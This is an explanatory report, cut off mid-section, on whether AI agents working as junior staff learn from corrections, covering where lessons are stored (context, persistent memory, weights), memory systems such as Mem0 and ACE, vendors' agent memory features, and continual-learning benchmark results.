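# Whether AI systems working as junior staff learn on the job, and how their use shapes later models

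## What could it mean for an AI worker to learn on the job?

Companies now give AI systems work that used to go to junior staff, such as matching invoices to orders, answering routine letters or fixing small faults in software. These systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The harness is the software around the model that gives it files, runs its tools and keeps any records that outlast a working session. People in junior jobs improve largely because somebody corrects them. Users correct AI systems too, but whether a correction affects the system's later work depends on where that correction ends up.

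### How a model gets its weights

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes how a language model generates text. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens based on the tokens so far, adds one to the end, and repeats this step until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. A modern model has billions to trillions of weights.

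The model's weights start out random. Pretraining runs the model over a vast body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly, which requires learning a lot of grammar and many facts. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to one request, each answer receives a score (the reward signal), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has human reviewers judge answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes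 its tests.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. It tests some of them and releases one. After that, the weights normally stay the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and that an updated version gets a new ID. It also warns that the surrounding machinery, such as safety classifiers and the logic that picks tokens, can change under the same ID and slightly alter behaviour. A small change in an assistant's behaviour is therefore not by itself a reason to think that the assistant has learned something.

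### What a correction does in a chat

When a user types "no, do it this way", the harness adds the sentence to the context, the text that the model can read while producing an answer. To get the next token, the computer turns the context into numbers and passes them through the weights, which stay the same. Changing the weights takes a second calculation, which uses a target or a score to work out how each weight contributed to the result, then saves new weights. Nobody runs that calculation in an ordinary chat. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model it did a good job does not change its weights.

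The correction can still work immediately, because the model's next answer is based on a context that now includes it. This is in-context learning, which means doing a task better because of something in the context, with no change to the weights. In 2020, researchers showed that a few worked examples in the context could get OpenAI's GPT-3 to do a task it had no special training for. In-context learning is limited by the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at one time. Context windows have grown large, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels by Transformer's estimate.

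Developers have several reasons to keep the weights fixed. The same weights serve many customers, so if every chat changed them, a malicious user could teach the model to be abusive, and even well-meaning users would gradually weaken its earlier training. Researchers have known since 1989 that when a network learns a new task through the same weights as an old one, the new learning can overwrite the old, a problem they call catastrophic forgetting. Developers also want customers to use the checkpoint that they tested.

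It remains a design choice, though. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at six American universities let a model edit its own 27 billion weights, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. One would want a worker's gains to build on one another, but these did not, because each session started from the original weights.

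### Where the lesson is stored, and who benefits

"The AI learned from its mistake" can thus describe several different events. The lesson may be stored in the context, in persistent memory (notes, instructions or records that the harness keeps between sessions and puts back into the context), or in the weights. Lessons also differ in who benefits. A deployment is one customer's or team's continuing use of an AI system for its work. Learning within a deployment improves that customer's own system, while learning across deployments draws on many customers' use and improves the system for everybody. Either kind of learning can use any of the three places, though people tend to assume that private lessons are always kept in notes and shared ones always in weights. The table gives an example of each combination.

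| Where the lesson is stored | One customer benefits | All customers benefit | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A clerk corrects the assistant, and the rest of that session's invoices come out right | The developer puts a notice about a broken bank connection into every open session for one afternoon | Only the text of current sessions |
| Persistent memory | The harness saves the clerk's rule in the firm's notes | The developer improves a written procedure using many customers' sessions and copies it to everyone | *s* |
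| Weights | A firm pays to have a model tuned on its own past bookkeeping | The developer trains its next model partly on records of many customers' use | *θ* |

The symbols in the last column come from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve over a series of professional assignments. (An agent here is a model that acts through tools over many steps.) It writes any act of learning as

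(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ is the weights, *s* is what the harness retains outside them, and *e* is the experience available to learn from: records of what the agent did and what came back, with any feedback. *U* is whatever procedure turns experience into a change, and *n* counts the updates. With frozen weights the right-hand side comes to (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so all the learning is in the notes. When a developer trains a new model on usage logs, *e* is a pool of many customers' records and θ is what moves. A correction that stays in one session's context changes neither, at least if *s* means only what survives the session, as it does here. (When *Continual Learning Exam* models an agent action by action, it counts the current context as part of *s* too.)

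The equation does not guarantee improvement, because an update can change *s* or θ for the worse. Under the benchmark's definition, continual learning means getting better through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities.

Two of the combinations are easy to overlook. One is a set of weights that a developer or cloud provider tunes privately for a single customer. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights θ and trains a small set of additional weights Δ, so that the customer's model uses θ + Δ and no other customer uses the Δ. Google lets customers tune its Gemini models this way on its Vertex AI platform. Transformer compares the added weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

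The other is the shared note. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba that uses many users' sessions to improve written "skills" (reusable instructions for a procedure), without changing the model's weights. It records each session in full, including tool errors, and groups the sessions by the skill they used. A language model then compares the successes with the failures and decides whether to refine the skill, write a new one or make no change. Overnight, the system tests the old and new versions on tasks from that day and releases the new version to all users only if it does better. The trial was a small simulation with eight users over six days, and the same model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, rewrote the skills and judged the rewrites.

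Ma and colleagues pool sessions from many users because one user's sessions seldom show whether a fix is generally right or only suits that user. *FederatedSkill* (2026) objects that such systems send raw records of people's work to a central server, and that a single shared library doesn't serve anyone's particular needs very well. In its system, users upload only proposed changes to skills, and the server uses these to build a different library for each user.

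### One correction, followed through

Suppose an AI system works as a junior accounts assistant at a builders' merchant. One supplier, Harcourt Tiles, refunds 5% of whatever the firm buys. On Monday the assistant enters a £1,000 Harcourt invoice at £1,000. A clerk tells it that the firm records Harcourt's invoices after subtracting the refund, so the figure should be £950.

The clerk's sentence normally stays in the context for the rest of the session, so the assistant can enter the next Harcourt invoice, for £400, at £380. Neither θ nor *s* has changed. In a long session, the text may outgrow the context window, and if the harness drops or condenses the oldest part, the sentence about Harcourt may be lost.

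Tuesday's session starts with a fresh context. If the harness saved nothing, the assistant enters £1,000 again, which annoys the clerk who has already explained the rebate clearly. If the harness saved a note and loads it into the new context, the assistant has what it needs to enter £950, and the change is in *s*. The note must be worded carefully. "Book Harcourt net of its 5% rebate" is correct, but "Book invoices net of rebates" will cause errors with a supplier that pays a rebate only if the firm reaches a yearly target. *EvoAgent* (2026), a framework for agents in foreign-trade offices, addresses this risk by having the user confirm every change to a stored skill. The harness must also retrieve the note when it is needed, and *EvoAgent* searches for the relevant skill by keyword, then by numerical similarity, then with a language model.

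When a colleague at the next desk opens a session with the same assistant, the weights are the same, so whether an earlier lesson carries over depends on where it was saved. The colleague's session will include a line from the team's common instructions but not a note from the clerk's personal memory. Saving the lesson in either place is still learning within a deployment.

Across town, a bathroom fitter uses the same AI product. Monday's correction normally doesn't reach the fitter, and it shouldn't. The 5% is a term in someone else's contract, quite possibly a confidential one, and the fitter may have no such arrangement with Harcourt. A more general lesson could be useful to the fitter, such as checking a supplier's rebate terms before posting its invoice. A shared skill could bring that lesson to every customer overnight without changing θ.

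Some months later the developer releases a new model. The correction can have shaped it only if somebody stored Monday's session, the developer had permission to train on it and selected it, and the training moved the weights far enough to change an answer. Anthropic, for example, says it may train on what users submit as feedback, what it flags for breaking its usage policy, and what users have opted to share for training, and that it may use the same material again for later models. Even if the session is used, one remark about one tile supplier among a very large number of records is unlikely to teach the new model the 5% figure. More plausibly, it would make the model slightly more likely to ask about rebates. The firm's own note is a more reliable way to pass on the figure, since the harness can give it to the new model on the first day. The invoice then comes out at £950, and a manager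 could easily think the new model had learned about Harcourt, when the figure came from the old *s* and only θ was new.

A human trainee would need much less setup. After hearing about Harcourt once, the trainee would probably remember it on Tuesday without a note, mention it to the colleague, and perhaps begin to wonder which other suppliers pay rebates. A trainee who moved to another company would take along the habit of checking and would hopefully keep the 5% confidential. Transformer explains part of the difference by the brain's division of labour, in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. It compares today's models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes tattooed on his skin. The comparison slightly understates the value of notes, because a firm can copy a file in seconds, along with any mistakes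 in it, but cannot quickly copy what one trainee has learned to thousands of other people.

### The economists' version of the distinction

Economists had separated private from pooled learning before AI systems took on office work. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020), a working paper later published in the RAND Journal of Economics (Hagiu and Wright, 2023), distinguishes across-user from within-user learning. Hagiu and Wright's example of across-user learning is Google Maps, where every driver's movements improve the traffic forecast for all drivers. A Nest thermostat learns within users, because it adapts to the household that owns it. In their model, a product is worth some basic amount plus *f*(*N*), where *f* is a learning curve that eventually flattens. For across-user learning, *N* is the number of customers the firm has served,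 and for within-user learning, it is the number of times the firm has served a particular customer.

The change in what *N* counts has commercial consequences. Within-user learning discourages customers from leaving, since a rival's product would have to start from nothing. Even so, Hagiu and Wright prove that, with identical learning curves, the winning firm earns more when learning is across users. When learning is within-user, customers who look ahead know that each purchase from the leader leaves the rival less able to offer them a good deal later, so the leader has to lower its price to compensate. An AI worker can have both kinds of learning, and in their model the combination gives each customer a reason to pick the product that other customers will pick. The builders' merchant, with a year of notes in one system, will care whether enough other firms use that system to keep improving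 it.

They also separate products that improve while customers are using them, as with shared skills, from products that improve only with the next release, as is usually the case with retrained weights. They don't otherwise consider where the lesson is stored, so their distinction matches only the columns of the table. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) extends the contrast to firms that learn by deploying a technology, either from their own deployments alone or from a pool to which all adopters contribute. It finds that competition can make firms prefer to keep their lessons separate even where pooling would raise welfare. The merchant would presumably also prefer not to pool lessons with a rival merchant.

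Hagiu and Wright's model assumes that *f* never falls, so more experience can leave a product no better but cannot make it worse. That seems reasonable for traffic forecasts, but it isn't a safe assumption for an AI worker, because an accounts assistant with a badly worded note about rebates will do worse work than one with no note.

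## How does an AI worker carry a lesson from one day to the next?

While its weights stay fixed, an AI worker carries over only the text that its harness saves and later puts back into the context. Developers use six main methods for this, often several at once.

| Method | What the harness stores | Who decides what to store | When the model reads it | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message, document and tool result | Nobody, since everything stays | At every step | Nothing, until the context window is full |
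| Summary | A short account of earlier work | The model that writes the summary | At every later step | Details that the summary leaves out |
| Notepad | Notes in files or records | The model, or a user who asks it to remember something | When the model opens the notes | Lessons that the model never writes down or never looks up |
| Automatic extraction | Single facts from conversations | A model that checks each exchange | When a search matches a fact to the current request | Facts that the extraction or the search misses |
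| Playbook | A growing list of short lessons | A model that reviews each attempt | At the start of each task | Lessons that look like duplicates of others |
| Skills and instruction files | Written procedures and rules | Usually staff, sometimes a model | At the start of a session, or when a task seems to need them | Anything that nobody wrote down |

### Keeping the whole history

The simplest method is to save everything and load it again the next morning, so that the clerk's sentence about Harcourt Tiles is still there word for word. Suppose the accounts assistant gets through 50,000 tokens a day. After 120 working days, or nearly six months, its history comes to

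50,000 × 120 = 6,000,000 tokens.

Anthropic lists a context window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model for technical work. The history would fill that window after 20 working days, or slightly sooner because the new day's work also needs room. All 120 days would fill six windows, which the harness could split between six calls to the model, but no single call would include the whole history.

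Caching makes cost less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading 6 million tokens once would cost $48 if a window could hold them. With caching, the provider keeps the results of the model's calculations on a stretch of text and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. Reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, or $1.20 for all 6 million. An agent needs many readings because the harness sends the whole context again after each tool result. Fifty steps in a day would cost $2,400 without caching and $60 with it.

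Filling the cache costs more than ordinary input. For the previous version of the model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists prices per million tokens of $10 for normal input, $12.50 to fill a cache that lasts five minutes, and $20 to fill one that lasts an hour. Neither cache lasts overnight, so the first reading each morning would cost more than an ordinary one. If Fable 5.2 follows the same proportions, caching 6 million tokens would cost $60 for five minutes or $96 for an hour, before the cheap readings begin.

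Even when a history fits in the context window, a model can have trouble finding one fact in it. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming questions and then asks for dinner ideas. They argue that models use distant text less reliably, and here the model has to find one remark among thousands of tokens about code.

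### Summaries

When the context is nearly full, many harnesses have the model summarise the session, delete the original text and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their contexts grow very long, includes a cruder alternative, pruning the context by fixed rules. It also tests telling the model after every tool call how much context it has left.

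A summary of the accounts assistant's week might read "Posted supplier invoices, adjusted some for rebates". That is accurate, but it leaves out the 5% and Harcourt's name.

Repeated rewriting can do much more damage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe an agent that worked through AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in everyday apps such as email. At every step, a model rewrote the agent's whole memory of useful strategies. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. This was a single episode, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens. A harness that kept the previous version of the memory could have restored it.

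### Notes and extracted facts

A notepad lets the model choose what to keep while it works. The memory tools in *LOCA-bench* let a model create, read, update and delete files that outlast the conversation. *Uni-Mem* (2026) trains a model to manage its memory with similar tools that act on single records. Its rules require a separate record for each new fact and let the model overwrite a record only to correct or replace that fact. "Harcourt refunds 5%" and "Harcourt's invoices arrive by email" are therefore separate records, so updating the refund can't accidentally erase the fact about invoices.

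How much notes help depends heavily on how well the model writes and uses them. When Anthropic had two of its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to a file of notes improved Fable 5's performance three times more than it improved the less capable Opus 4.8's.

Mem0, the system that Chhikara and colleagues built, doesn't rely on the assistant to take notes. After each exchange, it gives a language model the two latest messages, a running summary of the conversation and some earlier messages (ten in their tests). The model returns a list of facts that may be worth keeping:

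Ω = φ(S, R, mₜ₋₁, mₜ)

Here *S* is the summary, *R* is the set of earlier messages, mₜ₋₁ and mₜ are the latest two, φ is the extraction step and Ω is the list of candidate facts. For each candidate, Mem0 finds the ten most similar memories in its database by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model compares the candidate with those memories and chooses one of four operations. ADD creates a memory, UPDATE adds detail to an existing one, DELETE removes one that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. When a later question comes in, a similarity search picks the memories that go into the context.

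Suppose Harcourt cuts its refund to 4% in July. The new fact contradicts the old one, so DELETE removes the 5%. This works for July's invoices, but if an auditor asks in August why a £1,000 invoice from March went in at £950, the assistant no longer has the old rate to explain it. Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as links between people, places and things. It marks an outdated link as invalid instead of deleting it, so the assistant could still work out which rate applied in March.

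*MemReader* (2026) objects that most extraction is too passive, because the system just pulls facts from whatever arrives. Its larger model can save a fact, look up what it already has, hold an unclear remark until more information comes in, or discard it. The model cannot yet edit stored memories or detect conflicts between them, and *MemReader* lists both as future work.

Mem0 cut token costs by more than 90% compared with sending the full history. But the test conversations averaged only about 26,000 tokens, roughly half a day's work for the accounts assistant, and consisted of two people chatting about their lives. The results therefore give little evidence of whether the method would pick out the right facts from six months of invoices.

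### Playbooks and written procedures

Zhang and colleagues designed ACE to avoid the collapse they had observed. It keeps a playbook of short, separate entries and divides the work among three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reviews the attempt and draws out lessons. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or revised entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook, so no model rewrites the whole document. In their tests, one model played all three roles so that the agent couldn't benefit from a more capable model reviewing its work.

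Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. The accounts assistant's playbook might contain "Book Harcourt Tiles net of its 5% refund (helpful 9, harmful 0)". Periodically, the system compares entries by their embeddings and removes apparent duplicates. Zhang and colleagues let the playbook grow long because, they argue, language models do better with plenty of detail from which they can pick out what matters, while people often learn better from a concise rule.

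ACE can learn without being given the right answers, by using feedback from the agent's actions, such as a program's error message. This works less well in bookkeeping. If the assistant wrongly enters Harcourt's invoice at £1,000, the accounting software accepts it, and the Reflector gets no sign of the mistake until a clerk notices it.

Skills and instruction files are the most conventional method, since they resemble the manuals that firms already write for new staff. A person can read the procedure, correct it and see who changed it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents whose instructions, skills and files several colleagues can edit or restore to an earlier version. But somebody has to think of writing the lesson down. Anthropic recommends keeping short, stable facts in saved memories and longer playbooks in a repository that the assistant can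 read, because long entries leave less room for other memories.

### What products keep between sessions

Companies that sell AI "coworkers" promise that they improve with experience. What their technical documents describe is mostly some combination of the methods above.

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for developers to run agents. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context, and whatever the agent built up is lost at the end unless the developer has attached a memory store. The store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder, which it edits with its ordinary file tools. The harness adds a line to the agent's instructions giving the folder's location.

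Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a newer function, still a research preview, that reads a memory store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganised store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The original store is left unchanged, so a customer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* adds that the function can look for recurring mistakes and for preferences shared across a team. Customers can let it update the memory automatically or check the changes first.

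Claude Tag puts one assistant into a team's channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The earlier Claude app for Slack had no memory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, each thread now has its own session. When the thread goes quiet, the conversation and saved notes survive, but files that exist only in the assistant's temporary workspace are lost. If somebody brings the assistant into a thread already under way, it receives at most 50 messages, starting with the oldest, so in a long thread it could easily miss the decision that prompted the request.

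The assistant keeps notes for each channel, for the whole workspace and for each one-to-one conversation. Staff can tell it what to remember, and it also saves facts on its own. It can read transcripts of a channel's earlier sessions but can't search their full text, so Anthropic advises users to name a topic or period.

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how widely these notes are shared. *How Claude Tag works* describes everything the assistant learns in public channels as workspace memory, open to every channel. According to the separate guide to memory, a public channel can have notes that stay in that channel. The product is in public beta and may change, so a firm that cares about the difference would be wise to test how the product behaves.

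OpenAI's workspace agents are also assistants that a team can share. One built by the company's accountants prepares parts of the month-end accounts, including journal entries and reconciliations. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says agents "get better as teams use them", because they have memory and users can correct them. But according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and shares nothing between the two services. If a clerk corrects the agent in ChatGPT, colleagues won't benefit unless somebody with editing rights adds the lesson to the agent's shared instructions, skills or files. Administrators can export logs of when an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory.

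OpenAI is vaguest about Frontier, its platform for large companies that want to run many agents. At the launch in February, OpenAI (2026) said that AI coworkers would "build memories" and learn from experience as people do, and it now advertises "durable institutional memory" on the product page. Neither the announcement nor the product page explains what a memory contains, who can correct it or when an agent reads it. Both mention built-in evaluation, which could show a manager that an agent keeps making the same mistake, but someone or something still has to turn that finding into a lesson and store it.

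Sellers also quote customer testimonials, which are much weaker evidence than controlled tests. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, one customer credits memory with making its document checks 30% faster.

### Old notes and other people's notes

Anthropic warns in its guide to *Dreams* that agents' stores of notes fill up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries, because agents add to them bit by bit. It also warns Claude Tag's users that a note from a few weeks ago may describe an owner or a convention that no longer exists, and suggests a weekly review.

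After Harcourt's rebate drops to 4%, an assistant with no note might ask about it, but one with the old note enters £950 instead of £960, and the entry looks just like the earlier, correct ones. Updating the source doesn't always fix this immediately. A Claude Tag thread keeps the skills it had when it started, so an administrator's correction reaches only new threads.

Shared notes create a different problem, since one person's preference can change a colleague's results. One of Anthropic's sample instructions tells Claude to keep its replies in a channel to three sentences unless someone asks for detail. That might please the manager who typed it but annoy a clerk who wants a full list of unpaid invoices and doesn't know about the rule. Anyone in the channel can ask Claude what it has saved and correct it, but the clerk first has to suspect that a note is the cause. Workspace notes are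 shared beyond the channel, and if a public channel becomes private, the workspace notes that came from it remain shared until an owner deletes them.

Separate memories for each user prevent this, but then every colleague has to teach the same lesson. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, describes a compromise for Managed Agents in which the firm's standards go into a store that agents can read but not change, and each user or team has another store that the agent can edit.

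### When a good lesson reaches the wrong task

A correct, current lesson can still do harm if the harness supplies it for the wrong kind of work. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, using an agent that repaired faulty programs over 12 rounds. The programs came from nine families, each needing its own kind of repair.

In each round, the model Qwen3-Coder-Next repaired four programs. The same model, acting as an editor, then reviewed the failures and proposed new wording for a written skill of 360 characters. The harness tried the old and new wording on four more programs and kept the new wording only if it improved results on hidden tests for the current family of programs, without clearly worsening results on families from earlier rounds.

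After every round, the researchers scored the agent on a hidden set of tasks from all nine families, including families it hadn't yet met. With *U*ₙ as the score after round *n*, their main measure was the average over the starting point and the 12 rounds:

average performance = (U₀ + U₁ + … + U₁₂) / 13

An agent that learned but used a single skill for every task scored 0.713, lower than the 0.775 scored by an agent that never updated its skill. In each of the eight runs, the learning agent saved a rule from the first family of tasks, which concerned boundary conditions. The rule passed its check because there were no earlier families to test it against. It raised the score on boundary tasks by 0.398, but lowered the score on another family by 0.461 and on three more by smaller amounts.

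Cheng and colleagues then limited each rule to boundary tasks and gave all other tasks the original skill. Average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816, with a 95% interval for the improvement of 0.052 to 0.151. They calculated this by recombining answers the model had already given, so the improvement came only from changing which tasks received the lesson. With this method, the limited rule could not have hurt the other families, so the comparison shows how much harm the shared skill did, but not how well a working system would do.

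They tested working systems in 27 further runs, varying the order of the task families. Task-specific memory averaged 0.848, against 0.785 for shared memory and 0.793 for no learning. The agent saved 63 skills, and none lowered the next hidden score. But it never improved a saved skill. The checks rejected the proposed replacement all 17 times a family with a saved skill came up again, so the agent learned at most one lesson for each kind of task.

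The harness in those runs also had a label for each program's family, which invoices don't come with. When the system used a learned classifier to identify the family instead, average performance fell to 0.810, and 14 of its 46 saved updates hurt a family other than the one they came from. Retrieving the wrong skill was worse than retrieving none. On a final set of tasks, the agent scored 0.862 with the right skill, 0.764 with the original one and 0.686 when the researchers deliberately gave it a skill from the wrong family. *RIZZ* (2026) addresses the same problem by keeping separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, broader families and all work. It moves a rule to a wider playbook only when evidence from several groups supports it.

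Some of the lessons that agents want to save are simply bad, and Cheng and colleagues give a condition for when saving lessons pays off overall. Suppose a proposed lesson is good with probability *p*. A good lesson brings an average gain *G* and a bad one an average loss *L*, and the check lets through a share α of the good lessons and β of the bad ones. Saving lessons then helps on average only if

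p × α × G > (1 − p) × β × L.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70% of proposed lessons are good, and that a good lesson helps by 1 unit while a bad one harms by 3. If the agent saves every proposal, the average gain per proposal is 0.7 units and the average harm is 0.9, so the agent gets worse with experience. If a check stops two thirds of the bad lessons and none of the good ones, the average harm falls to 0.3 and the agent improves with experience.

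In the eight runs with shared memory, an agent that saved every proposal ended with an average of 0.703, and about half of its updates lowered the next hidden score. When the model judged its own repairs, it saved fewer lessons, but about half of those also did harm. When each family had its own skill, however, a looser check produced better average performance than the strict one, even though 11 of the 287 updates it accepted did harm. Both checks ran the repaired programs to see whether they worked. An accounts office would need a substitute for that test, most likely a person who reviews the notes.

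The gain also depended on the model. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the 27 runs with GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 0.909 with no learning and 0.914 with task-specific memory, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It saved only two skills across all 27 runs, probably because it could already do most of the repairs.

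## Do AI agents get better with experience at the same job?

An AI accounts assistant that books 90% of invoices correctly after six months may have been just as accurate on its first day. Its score reflects both what the model could already do and what the firm's notes have added. Even a rising score is weak evidence of learning, because the work may have become easier or the developer may have released a better model. To measure what experience contributed, someone has to run the same system on the same work with its memory emptied and compare the results.

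Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark around that comparison. Each system works through a series of related items while keeping its experience from one item to the next. It also does every item from a fresh start. For item *t*, the gain is

gₜ = aₜ − bₜ

where aₜ is the score with experience and bₜ is the score without it. If an item happens to be easy for the system, both scores go up and the easiness cancels out. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room the system had to improve:

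normalised gain = (A − B) / (M − B)

Here *A* and *B* are the average scores with and without experience, and *M* is the highest average that anyone could achieve.

Suppose one assistant books 80% of invoices correctly without notes and 84% with them, while another improves from 50% to 70%. The first is more accurate, but the second has learned more from the firm. The first assistant's normalised gain is (84 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 20%, and the second's is (70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 40%. The gain is negative if an assistant is less accurate with its notes than without them.

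### Six jobs with something to discover

The benchmark, released in June 2026, has six tasks. Agents fix faults in two open-source programs, map which radio channels are in use, estimate survival from a fictional disease, answer questions about a database, play poker and forecast furniture sales. Each task has hidden patterns that a model could not have learned in training, such as an opponent's betting habits. Two or three specialists checked that each task was realistic and that experience should help.

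In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. It may look things up with at most 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores

1 − (queries used / 15).

A wrong answer scores zero. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while one starting fresh would need two or three queries and score 0.87 or 0.80.

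After question 20, the database changes without warning. For example, Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains. A query that worked earlier still runs and returns a believable price, so the agent has to notice that the price is out of date. The accounts assistant has the same difficulty when Harcourt Tiles changes its rebate without telling anyone.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems, each combining a model with a way of carrying experience forward. Some kept the whole history in the context. Others used a notepad, the fact-extraction system Mem0 or the playbook system ACE. The remaining two were the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, which summarise a conversation when it gets long.

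The best average normalised gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, meaning that experience closed about a quarter of the gap between the model's unaided score and a perfect one. That average depends heavily on sales forecasting, without which it would be 16%. The normalised gains calculated from the published totals for each task were 71% in sales forecasting, 23% to 25% on the database, radio and software tasks, 7% in the disease studies and 3% at poker.

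Memory is also unusually useful in the sales task. Each year the agent sees one shop's sales for the past year, and the retailer discards older data. An experienced agent can build up several years of figures from three shops, while a new agent has to forecast from one year of sales at one shop. This is a real benefit of experience, but it comes more from keeping old data than from getting better at forecasting.

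### Is it enough to keep everything?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Sonnet 4.6 did score higher with the full history (25.4%) than with the notepad (18.2%). The results are less clear for GPT-5.4, the only model they tried with all of the main methods. The table shows its normalised gains in the June paper and on the leaderboard in late November, and the cost of one run through all six tasks.

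| Method, all with GPT-5.4 | Gain in June | Gain in November | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Mem0 tied with the full history on gain in June and is now slightly ahead. The full history still earns a higher reward, which determines the ranking. Reward compares every system with GPT-5.4 working without experience, so a system can rank well by being good from the start. Gain is the better measure of whether agents learn, and on that measure the evidence against memory systems comes mostly from ACE and the notepad.

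The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points either way for the full history and 6 for Mem0 in June. They probably understate the uncertainty, because Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it. On the software task, the five GPT-5.4 systems scored from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19 without experience. Their measured gains ranged from −0.8 to 3.0, so chance variation in the baseline scores could explain much of the difference in gains.

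Keeping everything also gets harder as the job goes on. The benchmark's series run from 12 sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker, while the accounts assistant's history would fill a million-token window in 20 working days. The results are a good reason for a firm not to compress its records too early, but they can't show what works best after six months.

The leaderboard is out of date in another way. In late November, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed 12 systems. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history was in first place with a gain of 24.1%, and Claude Code with the same model had the same gain. The newest models listed were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the spring or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 were missing, although all four appeared on other leaderboards on the same site. The page also lacked human scores,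 which Snorkel AI is working on for some of the tasks. Without them, it is hard to know whether a gain of 25% would be disappointing in a trainee.

### How experience goes wrong

Agents in the benchmark often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the disease task, one agent reached its fifteenth study with evidence from earlier studies about how family history and test results affect survival. The new study had not measured either. For 28 of the 36 patient groups, the agent decided that the definitions belonged to another study and submitted the same estimate for all of them. It scored 0.005, barely better than using the overall average for everyone.

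In sales forecasting, an agent made the opposite mistake and trusted the latest result too much. It scored 0.945 one year, decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. The next score was 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated the same product and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. Both scores were high and nearly equal, and they covered 75 predictions, so the agent could learn almost nothing about bed frames from them.

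Keeping notes could make an agent much worse at poker. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 when it had a notepad. The opponent's style changes four times during the task, so notes about a player who never folds may have hurt its play against a more cautious one. A person could make the same mistake but would probably notice after losing a few large pots.

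### Newer models learn more but are slow to correct themselves

In November, Huang, Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 20 models, including several that are not on the leaderboard (*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, 2026). Their benchmark has 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces and services, such as a cinema booking system, a clinic's appointment book and a factory's order system. The agent has to discover where things are and which rules apply. At 26 points the researchers change something without telling the agent. They might move a folder of deliveries but leave the delivery policy unchanged.

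Every agent used the same harness and did each series of tasks twice. In one run it kept its notes, skills and searchable history between tasks, and in the other the harness cleared them. Scores are out of 100.

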